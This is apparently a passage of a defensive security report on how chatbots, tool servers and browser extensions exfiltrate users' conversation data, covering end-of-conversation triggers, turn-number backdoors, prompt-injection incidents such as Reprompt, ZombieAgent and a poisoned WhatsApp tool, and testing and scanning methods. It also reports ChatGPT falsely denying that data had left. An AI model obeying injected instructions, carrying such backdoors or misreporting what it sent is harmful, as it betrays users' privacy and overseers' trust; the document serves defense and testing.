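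A trigger at turn 3 would catch more conversations, but it would fire long before the end of the longer ones. In the very long conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied, most disclosures came near the end, and a trigger at turn 3 or turn 9 would have fired before nearly all of those late disclosures. Dana is an unusually good target for a ninth-turn trigger because her conversation lasts ten turns and she has revealed all five details by the eighth.

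An attacker might combine a minimum number of turns with a trigger phrase. Lu and colleagues also tested a version that required the conversation to have reached its ninth turn and the user's message to contain a particular string. It activated in about 96% to 99% of the cases that met both conditions. Using a closing phrase as the string might prevent some early transfers, but it would miss every conversation that ended before the ninth turn and every user who left without using the phrase.

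The best sign of a turn-number trigger is the same odd behavior starting at the same turn in otherwise unrelated conversations. Tests have to be long enough to reach that turn. In *Screen Before You Serve*, for instance, conversations with simulated customers never went beyond eight turns, so the tests would have found nothing wrong with a model like Lu's.

### Events that the application can detect

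Software outside the model has better information about when a user leaves. A web page can run code and send a short message when the user closes or leaves its tab. On a phone, however, a brief switch to another app can produce the same signal as leaving for good, and the operating system may later shut down the browser without notice. A trigger based on these signals can therefore fire too early or miss the end of the conversation.

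A telephone chatbot gets a clearer signal, because the phone system reports when the call ends. A dropped call produces the same signal, though, so the user may call back to continue the conversation. Some software for building chatbots also provides a session-end hook, which lets a developer run code when the application closes a session. The hook depends on the application to close the session, so it won't run if the application crashes and may run days late if the application leaves old sessions open.

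An idle timeout treats a conversation as over once the user has been silent for a set time. If the software running the timer stays active, it hardly ever fails to detect the end, since every user eventually stops writing. But it can easily fire too early. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) plotted the pauses between messages in the same conversation and found that the vast majority were short but some lasted several days. A 30-minute timeout would have fired in the middle of those conversations, while one long enough to cover every pause would delay each transfer by days.

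Honest applications use the same events to save drafts, write summaries and calculate bills, so a request sent when the window closes is weak evidence of theft. A defender with access to the application's code can see which functions run when a session ends and what they send. A defender working from the user's device may be able to see a request leave as the tab closes.

### Fixed timers

The simplest method is to send whatever has accumulated at regular intervals, without checking whether the conversation has ended. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that stole people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek this way. The extensions checked whether an open page belonged to either chatbot, read both sides of the conversation from the page, stored the text in a database on the user's computer, and sent it to a remote server every 30 minutes. They also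 sent the addresses of all open tabs.

The extensions imitated a legitimate product from a company called AITOPIA and asked permission to collect anonymous usage data. They started collecting data when the user agreed. One carried Google's "Featured" badge. OX Security reported both extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and SecurityWeek later confirmed they were no longer in the Chrome Web Store. Together they had over 900,000 downloads, but that is an upper limit on the number of victims, since some people will have declined the request or never opened either chatbot with the extension installed. OX Security does not estimate how many conversations the thieves received.

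Using a timer to send the collected data every 30 minutes often produces nearly the same result as waiting for the conversation to end. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average session length of 13.2 minutes in the chat histories of 36 American undergraduates. If a session of that length starts at a random point in the 30-minute interval, the timer has a 44% chance of splitting it. In the other 56% of cases, the software sends the whole conversation in one batch, on average about eight minutes after the user stops writing. When the timer splits a conversation, the thief receives the rest 30 minutes after the first part.

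A timer that keeps running therefore still sends all the data from users who leave without a closing message, which a trigger in the text would miss entirely. However, a defender who can see the device's traffic may notice it connecting to the same unfamiliar server every 30 minutes, whatever the user is doing. The chatbot's own records would not have helped in this case, because neither the model nor the chatbot's servers were involved in the theft.

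### Activity after the window closes

In January 2026, Varonis' *Reprompt* showed that closing the tab did not stop an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's chatbot. The attack began when someone clicked a link to Copilot that already contained a message, which Copilot processed as if the user had typed it. That message led Copilot to contact the attacker's server, which sent back another instruction, and each reply led to another request. For example, one instruction asked for the user's location and another for a summary of the last conversation.

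The requests could continue because the user's login remained valid and the exchange between Copilot and the attacker's server did not need the page to be open. "Session" can therefore mean either the conversation, which seemed over to the user, or the login, which the chatbot could still use. Varonis does not report how long the requests went on.

Reprompt started taking data as soon as the user clicked, without waiting for the conversation to end. This removes a safeguard that the other triggers seem to leave in place. Closing the laptop stops a model that runs only in response to Dana's messages, but it may not stop a chain of requests already under way on a server.

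Microsoft patched the flaw used in the Reprompt attack on Copilot in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), and business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were never affected. Volvoikar (2026) notes in *Think Twice Before Clicking Links That Open AI Chats* that there is no evidence that criminals used the flaw. In June, Varonis reported a similar attack, SearchLeak, on the search function of Copilot's business version.

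Monitoring software on the victim's device would have struggled to detect Reprompt, because the later instructions came from the attacker's server and the first message did not reveal what they would request. The chatbot's operator can detect such an attack more easily, because its logs should show the chatbot still fetching outside addresses for an account whose user has sent nothing for some time. Volvoikar advises users who notice strange behavior to delete the chat and sign out. If an attack depends on an active login, this makes more sense than closing the tab.

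| What the software relies on | How often it misses the end | How often it fires early | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | Often: farewells appeared in only 12% to 23% of companion-style chats | Often if any mention counts, less often if only the user's own thanks do | A condition in a tool description or document; a long tool call after a polite message |
| Conversation length | Whenever the chat stays below the threshold; at 700 tokens or more, the test model still failed in 25% of trials | Nearly always at 700 tokens, usually by the second turn | Calls containing the history in long chats but not in short ones |
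| Turn number | In most chats if set at turn 9, since the median is about 3 turns | In every chat that continues past the chosen turn | The same behavior starting at the same turn in unrelated chats |
| Window closed or session-end hook | Sometimes, after a crash or a forced shutdown | Sometimes, when the user only switches apps | Code attached to the closing event; a request as the tab closes |
| Call ended | Rarely | Only when a call drops and the user rings back | A transfer just after the call, in the operator's logs |
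| Idle timeout | Almost never while the software is running | Sometimes, since a few pauses last for days | A transfer after a constant period of silence |
| Fixed timer | Almost never while the software is running | About 44% of the time for a 13-minute chat and a 30-minute timer, but the rest follows in the next batch | Connections to one server at regular intervals |
| No end condition (Reprompt) | Does not apply, since sending continues after the tab closes | Does not apply, since sending starts at the first click | Outside requests from an account with no recent user messages |

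## Where the collected data wait and how they leave

The user's details have to stay somewhere the thief's software can reach until the conversation ends. There are four main places, and a defender can search each of them, though usually not with the same access.

| Place | What a defender can inspect | What limits the search |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The full input that the application sent to the model at each turn | The input is gone after the session unless the application logs it |
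| Stored memory | The saved entries, and when the chatbot added or changed each one | Honest entries contain personal details too |
| Local file | New files and folders, and the storage that a browser gives its extensions | The software may delete its copy after sending it |
| Operator's logs and databases | Who has read or exported the records, and how long the operator keeps them | Only the operator, or someone with authority over it, can look |

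Dana's diagnosis will be in an honest chatbot's context window too. An instruction to move it, such as a line in a tool's description that requires the conversation so far as input, would be better evidence that the chatbot is sending data out.

An operator can store chats just as innocently. AITOPIA, the company whose product the malicious Chrome extensions imitated, tells users in its privacy policy that it saves their chats on its servers. OX Security considers this legitimate because the company discloses it.

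According to *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026), Claude's memory system condenses recent conversations once a day into a few paragraphs about the user, which it adds to every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history. Paul tricked Claude into sending his name, employer and hometown to an outside server while the conversation on the screen looked ordinary. Claude sent the data before it had finished its reply. An attacker using this method has little reason to wait until the conversation ends, because the memory already holds what the user said in earlier conversations.

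### Saving to a file and sending it later

*MalTool* treats saving data and sending it as separate behaviors. In local data exfiltration, a tool on the user's machine writes the prompts and tool-call records it receives to a file. In file-to-remote exfiltration, a tool reads a file, which may be one saved this way, and sends its contents to an outside server. Remote data exfiltration skips the file and sends the arguments immediately. A delayed theft would combine local saving with file-to-remote sending, so a reviewer who looks for both behaviors in the same code could miss it.

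Saving a file also looks less suspicious than contacting a stranger's server. The researchers had language models write 100 small tools for each behavior and ran six scanners on the code. All six scanners missed 67% of the tools that saved data locally, but only 5% of those that sent it immediately and 4% of those that sent a file. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed every one of these tools.

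The scanners did better when the researchers inserted the same code into real tools. They missed only 4% of the tools that saved data locally, compared with 9% of those that sent it immediately. Part of this improvement is misleading, because at least one scanner also flagged about two-thirds of the 1,147 harmless code repositories in the test. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing clearly malicious.

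False alarms can't explain all of it, though. Cisco's scanner flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless repositories, yet its miss rate for local saving fell from 99% to just under 10% once the code was inside a real tool. The researchers suggest that malicious code can stand out against the code around it, which seems the better explanation for this scanner. However, each test tool had only one malicious behavior, which ran every time the model called the tool, so the miss rates may not apply to code that saves data and waits for a signal.

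The malicious extensions stored chats locally in the browser between uploads, and Microsoft found signs of these extensions in the accounts of more than 20,000 organizations. The stored chats survived a browser restart, but the extensions deleted them after each upload, so an investigator who examined the computer a minute later might find very little.

G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) shows that one upload captured from a browser extension contained the conversation, its identifier, a link to it and the time of collection. The extension had encoded the upload in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Anyone can reverse this encoding, but searching the raw traffic for a user's name would not find it. Safety's *Sneaky NPM packages targeting Claude Code* describes a malicious package that created its own folder for stolen data and sent people's conversations with Claude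 Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to an outside server.

### Tool-call arguments

The model fills in a tool's arguments from whatever is in its context window, so a tool call can carry personal data that the tool doesn't need. Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, demonstrated this for the security company HiddenLayer with a tool that adds two numbers. Pearcy gave the tool an extra input field named after the conversation history, and Claude Desktop, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled it with the entire conversation up to that point. Other field names exposed the operator's standing instructions and the inputs and outputs of other suppliers' tools.

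Trail of Bits needed a written instruction in the tool's description to get the same result. In Pearcy's test, the field's name was enough, so a reviewer who reads only descriptions would miss it. Pearcy warns that the application did not always respond the same way, and gives no success rate.

The tool's code sent the history to an outside address during the same call, without waiting for the conversation to end. A supplier could easily hold the history on its own server and pass it on later, but the data would have left the user's control at the first call. The supplier would also need a trigger, such as the "thank you" in the Trail of Bits demonstration, to delay that call until the end of the conversation.

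Pearcy recommends detailed logging and advises developers of chat applications to block any tool with a field it never uses. Logging looks like the stronger measure. Blocking would miss a tool that forwards the conversation history, because that tool does use the field, and an application can't read the code of a tool on someone else's server. The call log contains the full argument passed to the tool. If Dana asked for the sum of two hospital charges and the resulting call ran to several thousand characters, the supplier would have trouble explaining it.

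### Addresses of pages and images

Software sends the address of a web page or image to the site's server in order to fetch it. Any personal data in the address therefore reach whoever runs the site, even if the page is blank. If a chatbot's reply includes an image from an outside site, the user's browser usually requests it, and the request appears in the user's network traffic. But when the chatbot fetches a page itself, the request comes from the chatbot operator's servers, so the user's network has no record of it.

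OpenAI tried to stop data from leaving this way by preventing ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opens. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around the rule. The attack arrived in an email, which ChatGPT read when the user asked for help with a Gmail inbox. The email listed a web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order, without altering any of them.

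Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who found the flaw, also used a shared file to plant two lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The first told ChatGPT to read the attacker's email and follow it every time the user sent a message. The second told it to save any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected account, but Babo found that ChatGPT could still read the memory first and then use the account.

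ZombieAgent did not wait either, and leaked data before each reply. It could have waited more easily than Pearcy's tool, because its instruction to save sensitive information would build up a store that outlasts the conversation. It would then have needed only an instruction to send that store later, but Radware does not report testing one.

Babo reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. The operator's logs would show a burst of requests to one site for nearly identical addresses. The user could also have found evidence in the list of saved memories, where an instruction to the chatbot looks quite different from a recorded fact.

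A company that monitors its own network would have seen none of these requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* makes this point about ShadowLeak, an earlier attack by Babo and two colleagues that also sent data directly from OpenAI's servers. New ways to get data out keep appearing. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, that let crafted content take chat data despite the restrictions of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The flaw was in ChatGPT's preview of HTML, the code behind web pages.

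### Connected accounts

A chatbot with access to an email account can send data out as ordinary mail. In September 2025, a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp stole email from real users. It was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and it posed as a connector for the email service Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17. Postmark confirms this account and denies any involvement. OSV, a public database of software flaws, also lists the package as malicious in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

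The number of victims is unknown. Koi, the security company that detected the change, estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the thief. Koi guessed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by an organization that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT counts only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm.

The server sent each copy with the original email rather than holding it for later. The thief had waited before that, releasing fifteen clean versions while people learned to trust the package. The server copied only email, so if Dana had sent her letter to the billing office through postmark-mcp, the thief would have received the letter but not the rest of her conversation.

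The tool's code, not the model, added the blind-copy recipient, so the application's call log would look normal. The evidence is in the mail logs, which Koi advises searching for the thief's domain. Koi also points out that copies people had already installed kept forwarding mail after the package was deleted from npm.

### Code-execution environments

Some chatbots can write and run programs, for instance to analyze a spreadsheet. ChatGPT runs them in an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that these programs could still look up domain names. A lookup uses the domain name system (DNS) to find a name's numeric address, and the query can be forwarded to a server run by the domain's owner. Data hidden in the name can therefore reach the owner without a direct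 connection.

The attack started with a prompt that the user pasted into the chat, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips. The instructions could also be part of a GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share. Builders officially cannot see other people's conversations with their GPTs, so a dishonest builder would gain a lot from this kind of leak.

Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor and gave it a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT discussed the results as normal while the researchers' server received the name and the GPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said they had not and that the file was only in secure internal storage.

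Check Point's explanation for the denial is that the model treated the environment as unable to send data, and so did not classify the lookups as a transfer. Whatever the reason, a chatbot's own account is not evidence of what it has sent. Users could not rely on the absence of a warning either. ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but the lookups did not trigger the approval request.

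The attack sent data during the conversation, and each new message could give the attacker more. It could probably have sent the data only once there was a sign that the conversation was ending, since the earlier messages stayed in the context window and the lookups were still possible.

OpenAI told Check Point it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on February 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw outside the research. The place to check would be the operator's DNS logs, which might show a series of lookups for long, unusual names under one domain.

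### Whether any live attack has waited for the goodbye

No publicly documented live attack appears to have held a user's data until the farewell before sending it. The Chrome extensions came closest, but they sent data on a timer.

This is weak evidence that nobody does it. Koi caught postmark-mcp because a new version of the package behaved differently, and OX Security could read the extensions' code. Outsiders can't inspect an operator's servers this way, so a dishonest operator might never appear in the public record.

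### How large the stolen data are

A conversation with forty turns of 150 words each, counting both sides, takes about 36,000 bytes at six bytes a word, including the space. A profile with ten fields of 30 bytes each takes 300 bytes, or 1/120 as much. Dana's five details, written as a list, take 77 bytes. An alarm that goes off at 10,000 bytes would catch the full conversation but miss the profile.

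Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. Many ordinary web searches are as long as Dana's list, so a threshold low enough to catch it would cause false alarms all day.

Speed is another reason for a thief who relies on the model to prefer the profile. To put the full text into a tool call, the model has to write out all of it again, about 8,000 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, that would take 80 seconds, and the user might well wonder about the delay. The profile would take about one second. Check Point's demonstration suggests that a model can condense the text, since the server received a name and an assessment instead of the whole PDF. An operator or a browser extension can copy the text directly, without this delay.

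The exit also affects how many requests the thief needs:

| Exit | Full text (36,000 bytes) | Profile (300 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call or one email | 1 | 1 |
| DNS lookups, with at most 253 characters in a name | At least 143 | At least 2 |
| One web address per character, as in ZombieAgent | 36,000 | 300 |

When each request can carry only a little data, waiting therefore loses its main advantage, which is that everything can be sent in one request. ZombieAgent would need 300 requests to send a profile that fits easily in one email. An alarm that measured each request separately would miss them, because every request is tiny. But the sample URLs that Radware published are about 50 characters long, so 300 of them add up to roughly 15,000 bytes. An alarm set at 10,000 bytes would catch even this small profile if it added up all the traffic to each destination.

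If a chatbot sends the profile in a single tool call or email, adding up traffic won't detect it. A defender has to inspect the request's contents or restrict where it can go.

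## Testing a chatbot for delayed sending before people use it

Before releasing a chatbot, a company can fill test conversations with invented personal details and look for those details in everything the chatbot sends out. Because the company made up the details, it knows exactly what to search for, which it won't know once real customers are using the chatbot. The test suits whoever runs the application, since users can't see much of the traffic. No published trial appears to have measured how often such a test catches a chatbot that waits until the end of a conversation to send data, so the steps are based on how known attacks worked.

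### Running the test

The tester starts by listing every tool the chatbot can call, along with its description, input fields and the recipients it may contact. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) offers one way to organize the list. Its framework collects the descriptions of public MCP tools, sorts the tools by whether they can bring in outside text, collect private data or disclose it, and then runs them to confirm. A chatbot with tools of all three kinds deserves the most testing, because injected text could make it call them one after another.

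The list should name individual recipients as well as services. A list that permitted WhatsApp as a whole would have allowed the attack described in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). In that attack, a malicious tool description made the model send a user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number through the user's own, trusted WhatsApp tool.

Next, the tester writes long conversations that contain canary data, which are invented but realistic details that reveal a leak if they appear where they don't belong. Each conversation needs its own set, because if 300 conversations all feature Dana Whitlock, a stolen copy of her name doesn't show which one leaked. The details should also come up one at a time, as Dana's did. If a request then contains her name and town but not her employer, it probably draws on what she had written by turn 4, even if the chatbot sends it hours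 later.

Card and account numbers should have a realistic format, since a trigger may depend on it. Creating a new email address for each conversation also helps, because any message that later arrives there is evidence of a leak, even if the tester's recording doesn't show it.

The conversations then have to end in different ways, because each ending can set off a different trigger.

| How the test ends | What it might set off | How long to keep recording |
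|---|---|---|
| Thanks or a goodbye, then another question | A closing-phrase trigger, perhaps more than once | Several more turns |
| Silence with the window open | An idle timeout or a fixed timer | Longer than any timeout, and at least an hour for a 30-minute timer |
| Closed window | Code attached to the closing event, or requests that continue on a server | At least a day, since some chatbots update their memory only once a day |
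| Session reopened after a restart | A tool that changes when it restarts, or an instruction saved in memory | Until the new conversation has ended too |

The recording has to include the recipient and full contents of every outbound request. In Invariant Labs' attack, the code editor Cursor asked the user to confirm a WhatsApp message that seemed to say only "Hi". The stolen text was farther to the right, and the user would have to scroll to see it.

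Finally, the tester searches the requests for the canary data. The data may be encoded in Base64, as in one malicious browser extension's upload. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so a word's encoding depends on its position in the text. "Harlan" can become SGFybGFu, hhcmxhb or IYXJsYW, and the search has to cover all three. The tester also has to join requests to the same destination in order, because an attack like ZombieAgent spreads one name over many requests.

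Summarized data is harder to find by searching for the original words. A model might turn Dana's Crohn's disease into "a chronic bowel condition". The tester can have another language model read the requests for their meaning, or repeat the conversation with asthma in place of Crohn's disease. If the request then mentions a lung condition, it carries the diagnosis. These methods don't work if the tester can't decrypt the requests. The tester can then examine only the destination, time and size of each request.

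### Paired replay

In paired replay, the tester runs the same conversation twice with one difference and compares the outbound requests. This works even if the tester can't read the requests. For example, one version of Dana's conversation might end with her thanks at turn 10, and the other with one more question about the letter. If only the first leads to a request to an unfamiliar address, her thanks probably caused it.

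In the closest published experiment, reported in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to upload the user's credentials to an outside address once the system date reached 2026. They then tested each model on two sets of 1,000 examples that had the same requests but different years. The models uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of the examples dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of the others.

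In these tests, the chatbot's replies never mentioned the upload. At least 95% of the time, the chatbot also made the tool call the user had asked for along with the upload. A tester who compared only the replies, or only checked that the requested work was done, would have found nothing wrong. Scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either.

This is good evidence for comparing requests, but the researchers knew which difference to test. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to try many differences, including the date, the user's region, the type of account and the ending of the conversation. The models also sent credentials immediately instead of saving up a conversation to send later.

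A tester can also compare runs with and without a particular tool. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the malicious tool supposedly supplied a fact of the day, and the model never had to call it. The call log would therefore have pointed to the wrong tool. A second run without the fact-of-the-day tool would have shown the WhatsApp messages going to the right person again. For a chatbot with ten tools, the tester needs one run with all of them and ten more that each leave one out.

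Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing is wrong. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but the tester should also test at the temperature customers will get.

Small differences also add up, and by turn 10 two runs of Dana's conversation may contain quite different replies. The tester can avoid this by saving the first nine turns and using them in both runs, so that only the last message differs.

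However, a saved conversation may lack the trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, built a backdoor that responds to the word "dormant" in one of the model's own earlier replies. Prompts designed to bring out the word succeeded between 22% and 65% of the time. After it appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests that followed. If the saved replies don't contain the word, a tester can replay them many times without activating the backdoor. The test therefore needs many different conversations as well as repeated runs of each.

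Canary data sent to an unapproved address is alarming even if it happens in only one run. Repeating the test matters more when the difference is ambiguous, such as an extra web search. Suppose the search appears in 6 of 20 runs with a goodbye and in none of 20 without one. If the goodbye had no effect, all six would fall in the goodbye group only about 1% of the time. If the search appeared in just one run, that run would be in the goodbye group half the time. A tester who makes a hundred such comparisons should expect about one result as unlikely as 1% by chance, and should repeat the comparison before accusing anyone.

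### How many conversations, and how long

If the hidden behavior occurs in 1% of test conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the tester needs 299 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. The tester needs 29 conversations if the rate is 10%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The number is roughly three divided by the rate.

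The calculation assumes that the tester recognizes every leak. If the tester recognizes only half of them, the test needs 598 conversations instead of 299. The conversations also have to differ, since 299 runs of one script at zero temperature provide little more evidence than one run.

Even 299 clean results apply only to conversations like the ones tested. If every test stops at turn eight and the behavior starts at turn nine, no number of tests will reveal it. Lu and colleagues, whose backdoor starts at turn nine, point out that longer tests cost more to run and inspect, so a tester with a fixed budget covers fewer and less varied cases.

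The table shows the chance of detecting each of three invented backdoors at least once in a total of 3,000 test turns. One fires in 1% of conversations, whatever their length, and the other two can fire only from the ninth turn onward.

| How the tester spends 3,000 turns | Any length, fires in 1% | From turn nine, fires in 10% | From turn nine, fires in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations of three turns | Over 99% | 0% | 0% |
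| 900 of three turns and 30 of ten | Over 99% | 96% | 26% |
| 500 of three turns and 150 of ten | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78% |
| 300 of ten turns | 95% | Over 99% | 95% |

Moving just a tenth of the budget to long conversations makes a large difference. Using only long ones looks best in the table partly because it counts every turn as equally expensive. If we include the earlier turns that the application resends, a three-turn conversation uses six turns' worth of text and a ten-turn one uses 55. The budget for 1,000 short conversations then covers only 109 long ones, which have a 67% chance of revealing a behavior that occurs 1% of the time. Short conversations also cover more topics and more ways of saying goodbye for the same money. A mixture therefore seems best, with a larger share of long conversations if the chatbot has access to email or other ways of sending data.

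The length of real customer conversations is a better guide for testing than a fixed limit of ten turns, because an attacker can always choose a later turn. If hardly anyone goes past turn 25 on a similar service, tests of 30 turns will reach nearly every trigger that could affect many people. Some tests should use long messages and others short ones, because a backdoor can depend on the amount of text instead of the number of turns.

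Saved conversations can also reduce the number of model replies a long test needs. Lu and colleagues built their long conversations by joining shorter ones, and the backdoor still activated at the intended turns. A tester could presumably do the same, giving the model eight saved turns and asking it to produce only the ninth. But detecting a tool server that counts the calls it has received, or application code that runs when a session closes, requires running the conversation from beginning to end.

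Raising the temperature may further reduce the number of tests needed. At a temperature of 2.0, Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored models made the hidden upload on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while a clean model trained in the same way never did so in 12,000 trials. For one backdoored model, the rate rose from 0.30% at zero temperature to 2.96%, so a tester would need about 100 prompts instead of about 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the upload.

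Sampling at high temperature could let a short test reveal a behavior that normally starts later, though nobody appears to have tried it on a backdoor triggered by turn number. It might work less well there, because Lu and colleagues' training lowers the probability of the hidden output at all turns except the trigger turn. Pallakonda and colleagues knew what the upload looked like and searched for that exact text. A tester who doesn't know what to look for would have to judge every odd tool call the model makes, and high temperature makes its behavior more erratic.

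Attackers' mistakes can make a chatbot easier to detect. When Pallakonda and colleagues used more poisoned training examples than clean ones, the models uploaded data without the trigger more than 10% of the time. About 30 ordinary conversations would probably be enough to catch such a model.

### Defenses against a turn-number backdoor

Some defenses try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Lu and colleagues tried seven on their models, with these results at the turns where the backdoor was supposed to activate:

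| Defense | What it changes | How often the backdoor still activated |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Removes words that look out of place in the user's message | 95% to 100% |
| Back-translation | Translates the user's message into another language and back | 95% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | 71% to 97% |
| Quantization | Stores the model's numbers less precisely | 87% to 99% |
| Pruning (one model only) | Removes part of the model | 52% |
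| New speaker labels | Replaces the markers for user and chatbot with generic ones | 86% to 100% |
| Rewritten chat format | Changes the labels, separators and message boundaries | 4.6% on average where applied |

The first two filters changed little because they clean up the user's words, which this backdoor doesn't depend on. Changing only the speaker labels left enough of the conversation's structure for the model to keep count.

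Rewriting the whole format worked much better. In the main test, the researchers rewrote 60% of the conversations, so the backdoor still activated in 39% to 46% of the full set. When they rewrote all of them, the rate fell below 5%, but the score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 46%, a loss few companies would accept. A model without the backdoor lost 47%, so the damage comes from the unfamiliar format.

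A tester can rewrite the chat format for an afternoon of testing, even if the model works less well that way. If a strange tool call appears at turn nine in the normal format but not in the rewritten one, the format may be part of the trigger. This is weak evidence by itself, because the rewritten format may also stop the model from making innocent tool calls.

### Scanning a model for unknown triggers

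Anyone who has a model's files can also scan them for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 outputs under different settings, and picks out recurring phrases. It then scores these phrases by their effect on the model's internal calculations and output. Finally, it uses paired replay, running the same prompts with and without each of the ten best candidates.

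The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to print a fixed sentence after a trigger phrase, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same kinds of models. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three model families where it finished in time. ICLScan detected between 0% and 67% in four families, even when the researchers gave it information about what the backdoor did.

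Delayed sending is hard for this scanner to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, but a stolen conversation is different every time. The scanner's last step would need a new score that counts unexpected tool calls. The scanner might find "thank you" if an attacker had trained it into a model as a trigger, but a turn number isn't a phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues excluded context-dependent triggers from their study. The scanner also can't examine a model that the tester can reach only through another company's service.

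Running a suspect model carries some risk, which one recent method avoids. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was trained from, and with those of a few clean models trained from the same original. The method looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger.

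That success depends on the attacker not knowing about the method. Khilar also built attacks to evade it, one of which reduced the result to 0 of 16, while another trained the model to hide the telltale changes without weakening the backdoor. The main experiments used models far smaller than those behind most chatbots. The method's output is a token, so it too has no obvious way to identify a trigger that is a turn number.

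Other methods help only partly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that produced phrases close to the trigger of a well-known test model, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A tester could still use such phrases to decide what to include in the next round of conversations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that simple classifiers in a 2024 experiment almost perfectly separated inputs with a trigger from inputs without one. But these classifiers work only if the trigger appears in the input, and a test that stops at turn eight would never include it.

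Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model from its original. The backdoored models had moved about 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as clean models that received the same training without the poisoned examples. To make this comparison, a defender has to train the clean model, which requires the supplier's exact training recipe. The researchers think a large public model library could do this but an ordinary user could not.

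A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model won't send data at the end of a conversation. Scanning a downloaded model is still worthwhile because it takes little work compared with running hundreds of long conversations, but it can't replace those conversations.

### Reviewing and pinning tool descriptions

A reviewer of tool descriptions should look for conditions that would reveal a trigger and for instructions about another supplier's tool. For example, the description of a tool that provides daily facts does not need to mention WhatsApp.

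Software can do some of this reading, with mixed results. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that its tool detected 367 of 491 poisoned tool samples (74.7%). In a smaller test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, reading the code caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, which the analyzer could not interpret properly. Running the servers and watching their behavior caught all nine. The test was small, but the failure on JavaScript matters in practice because postmark-mcp, the server that copied people's email to a thief, came from a JavaScript library.

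The choice of scanner also matters. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on malicious servers built for the study. One of them, mcp-scan, detected only four servers, all with poisoned descriptions, because it largely ignores the other parts of a server. In some categories of attack, it found none of ten servers, while the other scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, found all ten. A company that scans only descriptions would miss a tool that has malicious code but an accurate description.

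A review also covers only the version that the reviewer saw. Invariant Labs' server showed a harmless description when the user approved it, then switched to the malicious one the second time it started. Cursor and similar applications did not tell users about the change, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that current applications still don't. A tester should therefore restart every tool server several times during the test and compare the descriptions.

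With pinning, the application keeps making this comparison after the tool is approved. It saves the approved description, or a short fingerprint computed from it, and blocks the tool or alerts someone if a later version differs. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defenses for MCP, lists pinning among mcp-scan's functions, so that scanner may still be useful here even though it did poorly on whole servers.

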